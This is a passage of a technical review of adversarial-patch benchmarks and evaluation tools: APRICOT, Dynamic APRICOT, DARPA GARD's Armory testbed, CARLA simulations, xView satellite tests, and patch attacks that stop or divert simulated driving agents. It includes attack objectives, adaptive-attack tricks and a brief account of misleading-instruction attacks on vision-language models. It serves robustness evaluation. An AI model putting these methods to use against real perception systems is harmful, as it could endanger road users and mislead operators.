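Braunegg and colleagues next asked whether a defender could find the patches automatically. APRICOT is too small to train a detector, so they made three training sets by pasting artificial patches onto COCO's training pictures. One set had adversarial patches at full strength, another had them at a range of strengths, and the third, the control, had patches of random noise. They trained two detectors on each set, one to find only patches and one to find patches and COCO's ordinary objects.

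The table shows average precision on APRICOT's test photographs, treating "patch" as the only category and requiring an overlap of 0.5.

| Patches used in training | Trained on patches and ordinary objects | Trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full strength | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| Adversarial, mixed strength | 0.937 | 0.615 |
| Random noise | 0.936 | 0.478 |

In the first column, the control scored almost as well as the best detector, though it had never been trained on an adversarial pattern. It must have relied on features that noise patches share with adversarial ones, such as a regular outline, strong color and dense texture. Its training on ordinary objects would have helped it rule out other things with those features.

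Without ordinary objects in the training data (second column), however, detectors trained on adversarial patches did far better than the one trained on noise. So the adversarial patterns contained useful cues, but they added little once a detector had learned what ordinary objects look like. They may also help locate a patch precisely. When the team averaged results over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the best detector scored 0.686 and the noise-trained one 0.635.

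The mistakes fit the same explanation. The false alarms were mostly colorful objects with a lot of texture, and the best detector missed patches against complex backgrounds. Every APRICOT photograph contains a patch, so a defender cannot use the precision of 0.943 to estimate how many false alarms to expect on ordinary footage, where patches would be rare.

The patch detector depends on bright colors and texture, so an attacker could probably escape it by making a patch look more like natural scenery, or by optimizing the patch against the detector itself, as Braunegg and colleagues acknowledged. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) later found that most defenses improved person detection only slightly when the patches looked natural. Those patches were also weaker attacks. Without any defense, average precision for people was above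 71% under the two natural-looking attacks, compared with 34% to 44% under three conspicuous ones.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the defense best at locating patches was not the best at restoring correct detections. A high score for finding APRICOT's patches is therefore weak evidence that a defense would protect the detector's output.

### Looking for anomalies instead

The other defenses in the APRICOT paper did not need examples of patches. Two of them checked for suspicious detections among the 4,428 that a Faster R-CNN model made in the test photographs with confidence above 0.30. Patches had caused 273 of these detections.

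One method, kernel density estimation, compares the detector's internal representation of an object with those of other objects given the same label. If a supposed kite's representation is unlike most kites', the method scores it as suspicious. The other method randomly switches off half the units in one of the detector's layers, repeats this several times, and measures how much the predicted label varies. Both methods separated many of the false objects from the rest. Combining the two scores, using weights chosen on the development set, was only marginally better than measuring variation alone.

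This success may have little to do with attacks. Most of the false objects did not get the label their patch was meant to produce, and a detector that labels a printed disk a frisbee is likely to do so with low confidence. Ordinary mistakes can be just as uncertain. Braunegg and colleagues noted this problem and wanted more work on whether the scores differ between correct and mistaken detections. There were also too few examples to set a separate threshold for each category, since only four had at least ten fooling events.

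A third approach examined the picture in windows of 32 by 32 pixels, without using the detector. The team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on windows from ordinary photographs. It should reconstruct unfamiliar content less accurately than familiar content. Reconstruction error was high for the patches, but also for foliage and other fine natural textures, which would be a serious problem for a camera watching a tree line.

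### What a fixed set of photographs can test

Because the patches are fixed, a defense that handles all of them has been shown to work only against 60 patterns from 2019, all made with variants of a single method. An adaptive attacker would design a new pattern against the defense. The authors did not test their own defenses against such an attack. They called these defenses baselines and warned that they "should not be considered the answer".

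Because the patches are fixed, it is also easy to mistake the effect of changing the detector for the effect of a defense. Armory's *Scenarios*, the testbed's guide to its evaluations, describes APRICOT as a set of "precomputed adversarial images". It advises teams to keep one of the three original detector designs so that the test stays close to white-box, but permits them to change the model's learned parameters. If a team retrains the detector, the patches are no longer optimized for it. Attack success could fall for that reason alone, even if a new patch would work well against the retrained detector.

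APRICOT also has no pictures of the same scenes without a patch. GARD's main metric, DFOM, requires the undefended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking, and that figure is unknown for the ordinary objects in these photographs. Armory reports that Faster R-CNN's mAP on ordinary objects was 8.76% with the patches present, and 7.83% after JPEG compression as a baseline defense. It is impossible to tell how much the patches lowered the first score. On the patches themselves, compression lowered the mAP for the attacker's target labels from 5.70% to 4.59%, a small gain for the defender.

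Low attack success rates leave little room to measure improvement. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) reported that its defense cut targeted success on the development set from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3.

Yuan and Zhang (2026) pointed out in *AdvScene* that each photograph also captures only one distance, angle, background and kind of light. Researchers can compare large patches with small ones across the set, but cannot move one patch steadily away from the camera to find where it stops working. Zheng and colleagues varied the distance in a test of printed patches that hide people, and detection improved as the camera moved back. They also criticized APRICOT for covering too few kinds of attack, which is fair, and for not sorting its patches by detector, which is mistaken because the annotations record the detector used to make each patch.

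Apart from "person", APRICOT's target categories are mostly household objects, and its photographs were taken with phones in public places. The set has no military vehicles, aerial views or infrared images, so its success rates cannot be read as estimates for military sensors. The lack of military content was consistent with GARD's rules, which excluded military datasets.

In APRICOT's photographs, the patches are already part of the picture and the annotations are flat boxes. DARPA promoted APRICOT in 2021 as a dataset that lets users "project things in 3D", but that description better fits Dynamic APRICOT, a related dataset with green screens in place of the printed patches.

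## The Armory testbed and its green-screen patch test

An APRICOT photograph already contains the attack, so a team only has to run its detector on it. Most of GARD's other tests computed a new attack for each model, which takes a lot more software. Two Six Technologies built Armory so that every team could run these tests in the same way.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An Armory user describes a test in a short configuration file that names the dataset, model, attack, defense and metrics. One early scenario used RESISC-45, a dataset with 45 categories of 700 overhead photographs each, and a standard image classifier that the developers had tuned on it. The defense was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and may discard an attacker's changes with it.

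The user starts the test with a single command. Armory then downloads whatever the test needs, including the dataset, the trained model and a container, as its *Getting Started* explains. A container is a packaged software environment with its own versions of Python and the machine-learning libraries, so a test runs on the same software on any computer. Armory's *Docker* describes three standard containers. A team whose defense needs other software can extend one of them and name the new version in the configuration file.

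Inside the container, Armory runs the model on unaltered inputs, computes the attack, and runs the model on the altered inputs. Some metrics measure how much the attack changed each input, for example by the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Others measure how well the model did its task, with and without the attack. Armory can also record how much processor time the attack and the model used. It saves the results in a file and removes the container.

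Armory scores targeted attacks twice, against the true labels and against the labels the attacker wanted. Armory's *Measurement Overview* treats the first score as a measure of the defense and the second as a measure of the attack. A targeted attack can fail even though the model is still wrong, as when a defense changes a classifier's answer for an altered stop sign from "speed limit sign", the attacker's target, to "tree".

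Most of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the Python library that IBM contributed. DARPA says it began as a way for academics to share work. ART covers attacks that alter inputs, poison training data, copy a model or infer private information from it. It wraps each model so that every attack can call the same functions, such as one that returns the gradient of the loss. The same PGD code therefore works on models built with different machine-learning frameworks.

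Armory requires attacks and defenses to follow ART's format, so users can swap one attack or one defense for another. For example, a user can replace JPEG compression with a new defense by editing only a few lines of the configuration file.

In the RESISC-45 test, the undefended classifier labeled 93% of unaltered pictures correctly. One attack, a universal perturbation that added the same faint pattern to every picture, lowered accuracy to 6%. JPEG compression raised it to 40%. The other attack, a visible patch covering at most a quarter of the picture, lowered accuracy to 23%, and compression lowered it slightly further, to 21%.

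Even the 40% is probably too high, because the developers computed the attacks against the undefended classifier and then showed the same altered pictures to the defended one, instead of using an adaptive attack designed to beat the defense.

### Why repeatability mattered

Before Armory, researchers who proposed a defense usually tested it themselves and chose their own data, attack settings and code. DARPA complained in 2021 that there were few methods for evaluating defenses and that they "lack rigor and sophistication". If one paper reports 60% accuracy under attack and another reports 50%, the first defense may be better, or its developers may have stopped the attack too early. A shared configuration file lets a second team rerun the test, check the settings and try a stronger attack.

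A repeatable test can still be a bad one, since a weak attack will make a defense look strong on every computer. Armory's early scenarios also assumed that a human operator was at most passively monitoring the system, so they allowed any change that was not obvious at a quick glance. Armory's instructions were to "use own judgement" about how large such a change could be, so two evaluators could choose different limits, though the configuration file records the limit each one chose.

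Results could also change from one version of Armory to the next. The software index Ecosyste.ms reprints the release notes in *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. One update fixed a poisoning test that had been giving the attack an untrained model. It also added an improved attack on video tracking. A later update corrected a patch attack on systems with several sensors. A defense could lose accuracy after such an update without having changed, so it matters that Armory's results tables list the version used.

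An automated security check in August 2025, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, found that Armory's build files pinned none of their four base containers to an exact copy, and pinned only 1 of 29 software installation commands. If nobody has kept a copy of an old container, rebuilding it might therefore produce slightly different software.

### How the attacker reaches the system

Armory lists 15 baseline scenarios and labels the attacks in ten of them as entirely digital. Five of those ten test poisoned training data, and the other five cover speech recognition, speaker identification, image classification, video action recognition, and combined radar and optical images. The remaining five scenarios include physical-like patches, which Armory inserts digitally but renders with the scene's geometry and lighting so that they look printed. Only APRICOT's photographs, one of two datasets in a single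 scenario, contained real printed patches.

The physical-like tests mostly came later, with Dynamic APRICOT in 2021 and several tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, in 2022. They did not replace the digital tests; the release that added patches to simulated videos of pedestrians also added a poisoning test for spoken commands.

Digital access is more realistic for some systems than for others. In the video test, the system has to recognize which of 101 actions a clip shows, and the attacker is the person who made the clip. Digital access is realistic here because someone who uploads a video can edit every frame first.

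The speaker-identification test is less like a real attack in a room. It uses recordings of 40 people, and the attacker tries either to avoid recognition or to impersonate someone else. Armory assumes a "perfect acoustic channel", so the altered recording reaches the model without passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Some versions of the speech-recognition test add a second simulated path for the sound, much like an echo.

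The radar test requires the attacker to have the most access. A model receives a radar image and an optical image of the same place and assigns it to one of 17 climate zones, such as a type of built-up area. The attacker alters a patch in one of the two images. Altering the radar image digitally means changing the data after the sensor has recorded it, and someone with that much access could replace the whole image instead. Altering it from the ground would mean building an object that reflects radar in the required pattern, and the test does not include this.

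The table shows baseline results for three of the digital image and video tests. The last column gives DFOM, the share of lost accuracy that compression restored, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Attack | Accuracy with no attack | Under attack, no defense | Under attack, with compression | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs | Faint universal pattern | 93% | 6% | 40% | 0.39 |
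| Overhead photographs | Patch, up to 25% of the picture | 93% | 23% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Video actions | Changes of about one brightness step | 92% | 0% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Video actions | Altered border, 10% of the frame | 92% | 0% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Video actions | Patch, 10% of the frame | 92% | 2% | 1% | −0.01 |
| Radar and optical | Patch, 5% of either image | 58.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Compression worked well against the faintest changes to video but didn't help against any visible ones. Accuracy with compression fell from 81% to 23% when the attacker could change the video by about four brightness steps instead of one. A researcher who tested only the smallest changes would have overrated the defense, which is the mistake GARD was supposed to prevent.

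In the radar test, altering either image alone reduced accuracy to zero, so the second sensor gave this model no protection. The simple model processed the two images separately and then merged the results, so a design that checks one sensor against the other might do better.

The speech results are harder to compare because Armory reports word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 1 if the system adds enough words. Evaluators limited the attacker to noise at least 20 decibels below the speech, or at most a hundredth of its power. At that limit, PGD raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.46. With MP3 compression, the baseline defense, the rate was 0.53. Compression raised the error rate in every untargeted test that used it, including on unaltered recordings, where it went from 0.10 to 0.13.

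With the simulated second path, the error rate under PGD was 0.96 without a defense. The attacker optimized the noise for the resulting echo, which might otherwise have disrupted the attack.

A later version of the speech test added the subtler attack goal of changing a sentence's meaning while keeping the word error rate low. For example, adding "not" to a ten-word order reverses its meaning but produces a word error rate of only 0.1. Armory therefore also began to measure whether the transcript contradicts the original.

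### Fresh patches on green screens

Dynamic APRICOT combines real photographs with attacks that the evaluator can recompute. Braunegg and colleagues had photographed printed patterns, but MITRE's evaluators used photographs of green screens, and Armory fills each screen with a new pattern.

The dataset has 15 scenes, each photographed with three shapes of screen at three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 photographs. The screens are diamonds, rectangles and octagons, all familiar shapes from American road signs. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* groups the photographs in threes, with each group showing the same scene and screen from the three angles. Of these groups, 81 are for development and 324 are for testing. An evaluator can therefore check whether a patch works from several directions and compare near and far views of the same scene, which APRICOT's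 scattered photographs do not allow.

To make a flat pattern look as if it is on the screen, the software has to work out where each point of the pattern would appear in the photograph. The standard tool for this is a homography:

x = (a·u + b·v + c) / (g·u + h·v + 1)

y = (d·u + e·v + f) / (g·u + h·v + 1)

Here (u, v) is a point on the flat pattern and (x, y) is the matching point in the photograph. Each of the four corners of a rectangular screen gives two equations, which is enough to find the eight unknowns, a to h. The denominator produces perspective, so the far edge of a tilted patch comes out shorter than the near edge. The dataset also describes the natural lighting in each photograph, which the software uses to adjust the patch's colors.

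Call this whole rendering step R, so that R(x, p) is photograph x with patch p on its screen. For a detector f, a defense D that processes the picture first, and a false label y′ that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the patch that minimizes

L( f( D( R(x, p) ) ), y′ ).

L is the same loss as in APRICOT's formula, but this formula includes the defense. The attacker renders a patch, runs the defense and the detector, compares the output with the target, adjusts the patch and repeats. If the defense blurs the picture, the search favors patterns that survive blurring. The attacker can also optimize a patch for a detector that a team has retrained, which isn't possible with APRICOT because its photographs are fixed.

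Green screens make an adaptive attack possible, but building a good one still takes some skill. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a small change to the patch usually leaves a rounded number the same. The gradient through that step is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has to use an approximate gradient instead.

### What the baseline attacks achieved

In Dynamic APRICOT, the attacker tries to make a detector report a particular everyday object where the patch is. The baseline detector is Faster R-CNN, and the baseline defense is JPEG compression. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for two attacks on the development photographs, with a listed test size of 100. Target success is the share of attempts in which the detector reported the chosen object.

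| Attack | Patch size | Target success, no defense | Target success, JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | All | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Masked PGD | Small | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Masked PGD | Medium | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masked PGD | Large | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robust DPatch | All | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Robust DPatch | Small | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Robust DPatch | Medium | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Robust DPatch | Large | 0.55 | 0.63 |

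Masked PGD, which is ordinary PGD that directly optimizes only the pixels in the patch area, worked almost every time. Robust DPatch worked a little more than half the time. It optimizes the patch to keep working when the image is rotated or its brightness changes, which is closer to the conditions a printed patch must work under.

Compression did not protect against either attack. Robust DPatch did slightly better with compression, but a difference of 5 percentage points could easily be chance in a test of this size. The listed test size cannot be exactly right for every row, because the development set has only 243 photographs, too few for separate groups of 100 small, medium and large patches.

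Armory also reports mean average precision for the attacker's labels, but this adds little. Every value in the table is 7/11, 8/11, 10/11 or 11/11, rounded to two decimal places. The software probably used an old version of the metric that checks precision at only eleven levels of recall, so the score moves in steps of about 0.09 and doesn't show smaller differences.

These success rates are far higher than in APRICOT, where the best white-box result for printed patches was 17%, also with Faster R-CNN. Patch size mattered much less than it had in APRICOT. Part of the gap in success rates must come from optimizing patches for known photographs. Some of it may come from not printing and photographing the patches, and some from differences in how large they appear. Nobody can separate these causes with the published numbers, but evaluators could do so by printing some of the Dynamic APRICOT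 patches, putting them where the green screens stood and photographing them.

The green screens would also have made it easy to run the control that APRICOT lacked, in which an evaluator renders a blank card or an ordinary picture of the target object in the same place and compares the results. The baseline table has no such control. The omission matters less for Masked PGD than for weaker attacks, because a blank card is unlikely to produce a chosen label 99% of the time.

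A more serious problem is that the dataset doesn't label ordinary background objects, such as cars, so evaluators can measure whether an attack made the detector report the false object, but not whether the detector still finds real ones. A defense that blanked out the whole picture would get a perfect score, because target success would fall to zero. Any claim that a defense works on Dynamic APRICOT therefore needs a second test, on labeled photographs, to check how the defense affects normal detection.

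### What the rendering leaves out

A rendered patch is never printed, and printers cannot reproduce every color on a screen. Glossy paper also reflects light differently depending on the camera's position. Card can bend, as it visibly did in about a quarter of APRICOT's photographs, but a homography assumes that the patch is flat.

The camera took its picture before the patch was added, so its exposure and focus also couldn't adjust to the patch. A large bright patch might make a phone camera darken the rest of the scene or focus differently. Lens blur, sensor noise and the phone's automatic sharpening would also alter a printed pattern, and could remove some of the detail an attack depends on. Unless the rendering imitates all these effects, an attacker will probably find it easier to get a rendered patch working than a printed one.

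The attacker also gets information that would be hard to obtain outdoors. The software optimizes a patch for a single photograph, using the exact position of the screen and a record of the light. Someone who puts up a sign by a road has to choose the pattern beforehand, without knowing how fast the next car will approach or whether the sun will be out. Three distances, heights and angles are a small sample of the possible viewing conditions.

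Rendering errors can also make a defense look better than it is. In July 2023, programmers using one of Armory's simulated video datasets noticed that the recorded corners of the green screen drifted in some frames, so a patch would appear to "move" although the screen was fixed. A defense that looks for objects moving implausibly between frames, as Intel and Georgia Tech had proposed, could catch such a patch because of the error in the data. The programmers wrote a program to recalculate the corners, which they describe in Ecosyste.ms' *Homography-based Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates*.

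### The software after GARD

Two Six Technologies published the last version of the original Armory, 0.19.2, on November 14, 2023. It fixed a bug in the poisoning tests. The October version was for the program's eighth evaluation. The developers last changed the code in January 2024 and, according to the documentation for its successor, archived the project that year. Ecosyste.ms still listed it as unarchived in August 2025, but with no recent activity.

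The successor, *Armory-library*, is a Python library that users call from their own programs. It still tests a model first on normal data, then under attack, then under attack with a defense. The US Army helped pay for it. So far it specializes in attacks that alter inputs, with poisoning planned for later, so anyone who wants to repeat GARD's poisoning tests needs the old software. As of October 2025, its latest release was version 24.6.1, from June 26, 2024, although Ecosyste.ms recorded changes to the code as late as July 2025.

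Researchers have since built similar platforms for newer kinds of model. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) presents one for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in words. Like Armory, RedPhys lets users swap datasets, attacks, defenses and models. Its benchmark has 832 questions about scenes such as traffic and robot arms, and applies 12 attacks to 13 models. For each scene, an AI system chooses a plausible wrong answer, such as that a car is about to turn left, so that different targeted attacks can aim for the same error.

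"Physical" in RedPhys refers to the tasks, and some of the attacks are purely digital. The attacker also has much less access than in Armory's white-box tests, because every attack is a transfer attack, and the attacker gets only one try and can't adapt to a defense.

Adding misleading instructions to the question worked best, with an average reported success rate of 64.8% across the models. An attack confined to plausible regions of the picture, the closest equivalent to a patch, had the lowest rate, 33.0%. But the models got 32.9% of the questions wrong with no attack, and for each of the 13 models, the reported success rate of this attack is within 3 percentage points of the model's ordinary error rate. RedPhys apparently counts as successes the questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and the patch-like attack added almost no errors.

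Lou and colleagues included a kind of control that APRICOT and Dynamic APRICOT lack. They blended each picture with a picture of the target scene, without optimizing anything, and got a success rate of 44.8%. Several optimized attacks scored only a few points higher. The weak result for patches is consistent with the 0.99 in Dynamic APRICOT, because there the attacker could optimize each patch on the detector under test.

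## Patches in simulated streets, drone views and satellite images

Dynamic APRICOT uses real color photographs, which don't capture motion or depth. GARD's evaluators also wanted to attack systems that track people through a video, or that combine a camera with a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in the scene. They built these tests in CARLA, a driving simulator that draws streets, cars and pedestrians with a video-game engine.

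### Why use a simulator

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that Intel and MITRE built under GARD to collect data in the CARLA simulator. The user lists the sensors, weather and people in a configuration file, along with a seed number that fixes the simulator's random choices. In one example, two pedestrians walk past each other while a color camera, a depth camera and a labeling sensor record 300 frames from the same spot. Another team can use the file to recreate the scene or to change only the weather, for example from sunshine to fog.

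Outdoors, it is very hard to give two sensors the same viewpoint, and someone has to draw the boxes around objects by hand. The CARLA simulator already has the position of every object. Testing attacks in simulation is also cheaper because nobody has to paint a real car. Liu and colleagues put an adversarial texture on a simulated Tesla, which a model then labeled an orange. *PADetBench* (2024), a later simulated benchmark, compares 20 physical attacks on 48 detectors. It uses simulation partly because nobody can photograph the same real scene twice with only the patch changed.

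CARLA can also render the patch as a texture on an object in the scene, so shadows and reflections fall on it naturally. Liu and colleagues compared this with pasting the patch onto the finished image. In their example, the pasted patch had no shadow on it, although the sidewalk around it was shaded. Dynamic APRICOT's color correction looked better than simple pasting but left noticeable artifacts. Armory's own CARLA tests still inserted patches digitally, on green screens.

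### Detecting objects from the street and from above

Armory has four CARLA tasks: detecting objects from street level, detecting them from overhead, tracking one pedestrian, and tracking several. Unlike in Dynamic APRICOT, any error in these tasks helps the attacker.

The table shows how undefended detectors performed against Adversarial Patch, the stronger of Armory's two baseline attacks. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports the street-level results and the first overhead results. The other results come from a later version of the overhead test, for which Armory lists two sets of 25 images, named "hallucination" and "disappearance". The last two columns give figures without the attack and with it, in that order.

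| Test | Images | Sensors | mAP, no attack | mAP, attack | Objects missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street level | 20 | Color | 0.79 | 0.38 | 16% → 40% | 4.1 → 42.6 |
| Street level | 20 | Color and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3% → 21% | 1.0 → 22.6 |
| Overhead, first version | 15 | Color | 0.60 | 0.04 | 42% → 81% | 3.6 → 54.1 |
| Overhead, first version | 15 | Color and depth | 0.58 | 0.19 | 39% → 72% | 0.8 → 15.8 |
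| Overhead, hallucination set | 25 | Color | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% → 100% | 3.6 → 100.0 |
| Overhead, hallucination set | 25 | Color and depth | 0.78 | 0.20 | 10% → 69% | 3.0 → 92.7 |
| Overhead, disappearance set | 25 | Color | 0.74 | 0.01 | 25% → 98% | 5.4 → 99.2 |
| Overhead, disappearance set | 25 | Color and depth | 0.76 | 0.55 | 17% → 36% | 3.3 → 6.2 |

These effects are large for such small patches. In the version of the street-level test set that Armory documents, no green screen covers more than 1% of the picture. The samples are small, but even with only 15 images, chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.60 to 0.04.

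The choice of attack made a big difference. On the same 20 street-level images, Robust DPatch, the other baseline attack, lowered mAP only from 0.79 to 0.72. Unlike Adversarial Patch, it cannot compute gradients through the step that inserts the patch into the scene. An evaluator who ran only Robust DPatch would have concluded that the undefended detector was fairly robust.

False detections caused much of the damage. In the hallucination set, Robust DPatch cut the color detector's mAP from 0.74 to 0.32, but the detector still found 78% of the real objects, down from 80%. False detections rose from 3.6 to 30.3 per image, and many of them must have received higher confidence scores than correct ones to lower mAP this much.

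The table lists exactly 100 false detections, which suggests that the detector had reached its limit on boxes per image. If so, it may have left out some of the "missed" objects because false detections had higher confidence. This is still a failure, but it is different from making a car undetectable, and an operator would immediately notice 100 false objects.

### Attacking color and depth together

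In tests with two sensors, Armory gives the detector six channels, three for color and three for depth. The attacker can change both color and depth within the patch area. A setting limits how much the attacker can change the surface's apparent distance. The limit was 3 meters in most tests and 3 centimeters in the first overhead test.

A flat printed sheet cannot reproduce the computed depths. To carry out the attack outdoors, someone would have to build a surface with bumps and hollows that match them. Relief of 3 centimeters is plausible for a molded panel, but 3 meters would take a large structure. Armory's settings limit the depth of the relief but do not require that the surface be possible to build.

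Adding depth helped in every test, but by very different amounts. At street level, the two detectors lost almost the same amount of mAP (0.41 and 0.40), and the one with depth scored higher under attack mainly because it also scored higher without the attack. In the first overhead test, depth prevented most of the false detections, but under attack the detector correctly found only 23% of the objects, compared with 19% using color alone. In the later overhead test, the detector with depth kept an mAP of 0.55 on one set of images but fell to 0.20 on the other.

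Part of the advantage in the later test may come from a less well-tuned attack on color and depth, since Armory used different step sizes and numbers of steps for the two detectors. A second sensor evidently makes attacks harder, but these results are too uneven to show reliably how much harder.

### Following pedestrians through a video

In the tracking tasks, the attacker must use one texture for the whole video, because a printed poster's pattern cannot change between frames. The patch may still change size, shape and position in the picture as the camera moves.

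As in Dynamic APRICOT, however, the attacker can optimize the patch on the same footage that evaluators use to score it. Liu and colleagues studied a patch on a wall that a child walks past. A patch computed from one tracking video overfitted to that video. One computed from five videos worked better, and one computed from ten worked best, even on people who approached from other directions. Success on one known video is therefore weak evidence of how the same patch would affect the next passer-by, but an attacker with more footage can make a patch that generalizes better.

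To track a single pedestrian, Armory uses the GOTURN tracker and measures the average overlap, or intersection over union, between its box and the person's true box. According to Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, the patch lowered this average from 0.52 to 0.15 on 20 test videos. For two boxes of equal size, 0.52 means a sideways error of about a third of the box's width, and 0.15 means an error of about three quarters. The average could also come from a mix of frames in which the tracker did well and frames in which it had lost the person completely.

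Tracking several people is harder to score, because the tracker must find each person and also keep track of who is who. Armory uses HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which combines two scores. Detection accuracy is

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of people missed, counted in each frame, and FP the number of false detections. Association accuracy, AssA, applies the same kind of ratio to identities. For each correct detection, it compares the track the tracker assigned with the person's true path, then averages the results. At a given overlap threshold,

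HOTA = √(DetA × AssA),

and the final score is the average over a range of thresholds.

Suppose a tracker finds a lone pedestrian in all 100 frames of a video, but after frame 60 it treats her as a new person. DetA is 1. The first 60 detections belong to a track that covers 60% of her path, and the other 40 to a track that covers 40%. AssA is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, and HOTA is 0.72.

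Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives results only for the 20 development videos. The patch lowered HOTA from 0.55 to 0.32. DetA fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while AssA fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.57.

This pattern suggests that the patch created many false people or hid some pedestrians for the whole video. If the tracker had instead kept losing pedestrians partway through their walks, AssA would also have fallen a lot, because gaps in a path lower it. The tracker gets its boxes from Faster R-CNN, the same detector design that produced many false detections in the still images.

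### When CARLA renders the patch

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) tested whether overhead patches still work when CARLA renders them. The images released from GARD's seventh evaluation lacked the information needed for this test, so the team, mostly from Intel, built 20 similar scenes in CARLA. They used Armory's detector for color images and measured average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

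The detector scored 44.7% with plain green screens. A patch made with settings based on Armory's example attack lowered the score only to 38.7% after CARLA rendered it. The lighting, materials and nearby objects apparently removed most of the patch's effect.

Xu and colleagues then developed an attack that, at each step, renders the current patch in CARLA and measures the detector's loss on the resulting picture. CARLA cannot supply gradients, so the attack computes them as if a simple perspective transformation had drawn the patch. This approximation works because brightening a point on the patch generally brightens the matching point in the picture, so the attacker gets the direction of the change right even if its size is wrong.

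Average precision fell to 0%. In a second version, the patch started as a painting, and the attacker could change each of its color values by at most 8 out of 255, which is hard to see. Average precision still fell from 43.3% to 4.2%, so a defender cannot count on a patch looking strange.

The near-zero scores in Armory's overhead test depend on an attacker who can predict how the patch will look to the camera. The attacker can check this at every step in a simulator, but outdoors they would have to print, place and photograph each new version. Xu and colleagues did something similar indoors with six ordinary photographs and an office printer, and needed 113 printouts in total. The classifier labeled five of the six unaltered photographs correctly. It still got three right after an ordinary PGD attack limited to 4 steps out of 255, but none after the attack that used feedback from the printed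 versions.

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) also renders the patch in CARLA, on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck, but the attacker optimizes it on 100 pictures taken around that spot and the evaluators score it on 50 others. The attacker knows the place in advance but not the exact view, which is closer to the position of someone who rents a billboard.

CARLA-GeAR also includes the controls missing from APRICOT. Each test repeats the same 50 views with the adversarial patch, a random patch and no patch. CARLA-GeAR covers 2D and 3D object detection, depth estimation from one camera, and semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel.

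For 2D detection, Nesti and colleagues found that the patches consistently had little effect on mAP. They blamed the metric, because they could see detection errors in the images. That is plausible, since a few phantom objects near a billboard may hardly change the average. The patches also had to work from unfamiliar views, which probably explains part of the difference from Armory's results. Nesti and colleagues also warn that CARLA's images clearly differ from real street photographs, so it is uncertain how well any of these findings apply to real roads.

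### Satellite images

The GARD test closest to aerial reconnaissance used xView, a public set of satellite images with labeled objects. Armory's version has about 78,000 square tiles, each 300 to 500 pixels wide, and covers 62 classes of object. The images have no green screens, so the software pastes the patch directly onto the tile. This causes less distortion than in a street scene, because the camera looks down on a patch lying flat on the ground, but it leaves out shadows and haze.

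Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) reports that an undefended Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 0.284 on 100 images without an attack.

| Patch size in pixels | mAP, Masked PGD | mAP, Robust DPatch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.193 |
| 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.184 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.173 |

Under Masked PGD, the 75-pixel patch cut the detector's score by three quarters, a larger proportional drop than the street-level patch caused. But the absolute drop was only 0.21, about half that of the street-level detector. Enlarging the patch to 100 pixels did not make the attack more effective.

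The low starting score makes the fall hard to interpret, because a class the detector never finds cannot get any worse. An mAP of 0.284 could mean that the detector was poor at every class, or that it scored about 0.57 on half the classes and zero on the rest. In the second case, it might be quite useful for the objects it could detect, and the same attack would do much more practical harm. Armory's table does not break the results down by class.

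The effect of an attack also depends on how analysts use the detector. Analysts who check every image themselves already expect a system this weak to miss things, so the attacker gains little. But if they use the detector to decide which images to open, they may never see an object it misses.

The patch would be hard to hide from anyone who looked. At xView's resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel, an attacker would need to spread out a patterned sheet more than 22 meters on each side, nearly the length of a tennis court, to cover 75 pixels by 75. IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, found in preliminary work on overhead images that patches may fool object detectors but are easy to find. It questioned whether such patches count as camouflage.

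*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a test in which a drone filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with and without patches in the scene. Environmental effects distorted the patches and made the Jeep harder for the model to identify.

### From a fooled model to a misled vehicle

All of Armory's CARLA tests score a model's output, but a car does not act on that output alone. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked complete driving agents, which combine a vision model with other software and control a simulated car. They chose three open-source agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from a public CARLA competition and did not modify the agents' code for the main attacks.

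The attacker knows the parameters of the vision model but not the agent's other rules, and can place one printed patch in a public spot. Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the spot several times to record images from its camera. They then optimized a patch on those images, placed it in CARLA and had the agent drive through again. They tested two kinds of patches, which were meant to either stop the car or make it leave its lane.

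TCP and NEAT use their models to predict waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach next. With the car at (0, 0), the stopping attack looks for a patch that minimizes

A = Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²),

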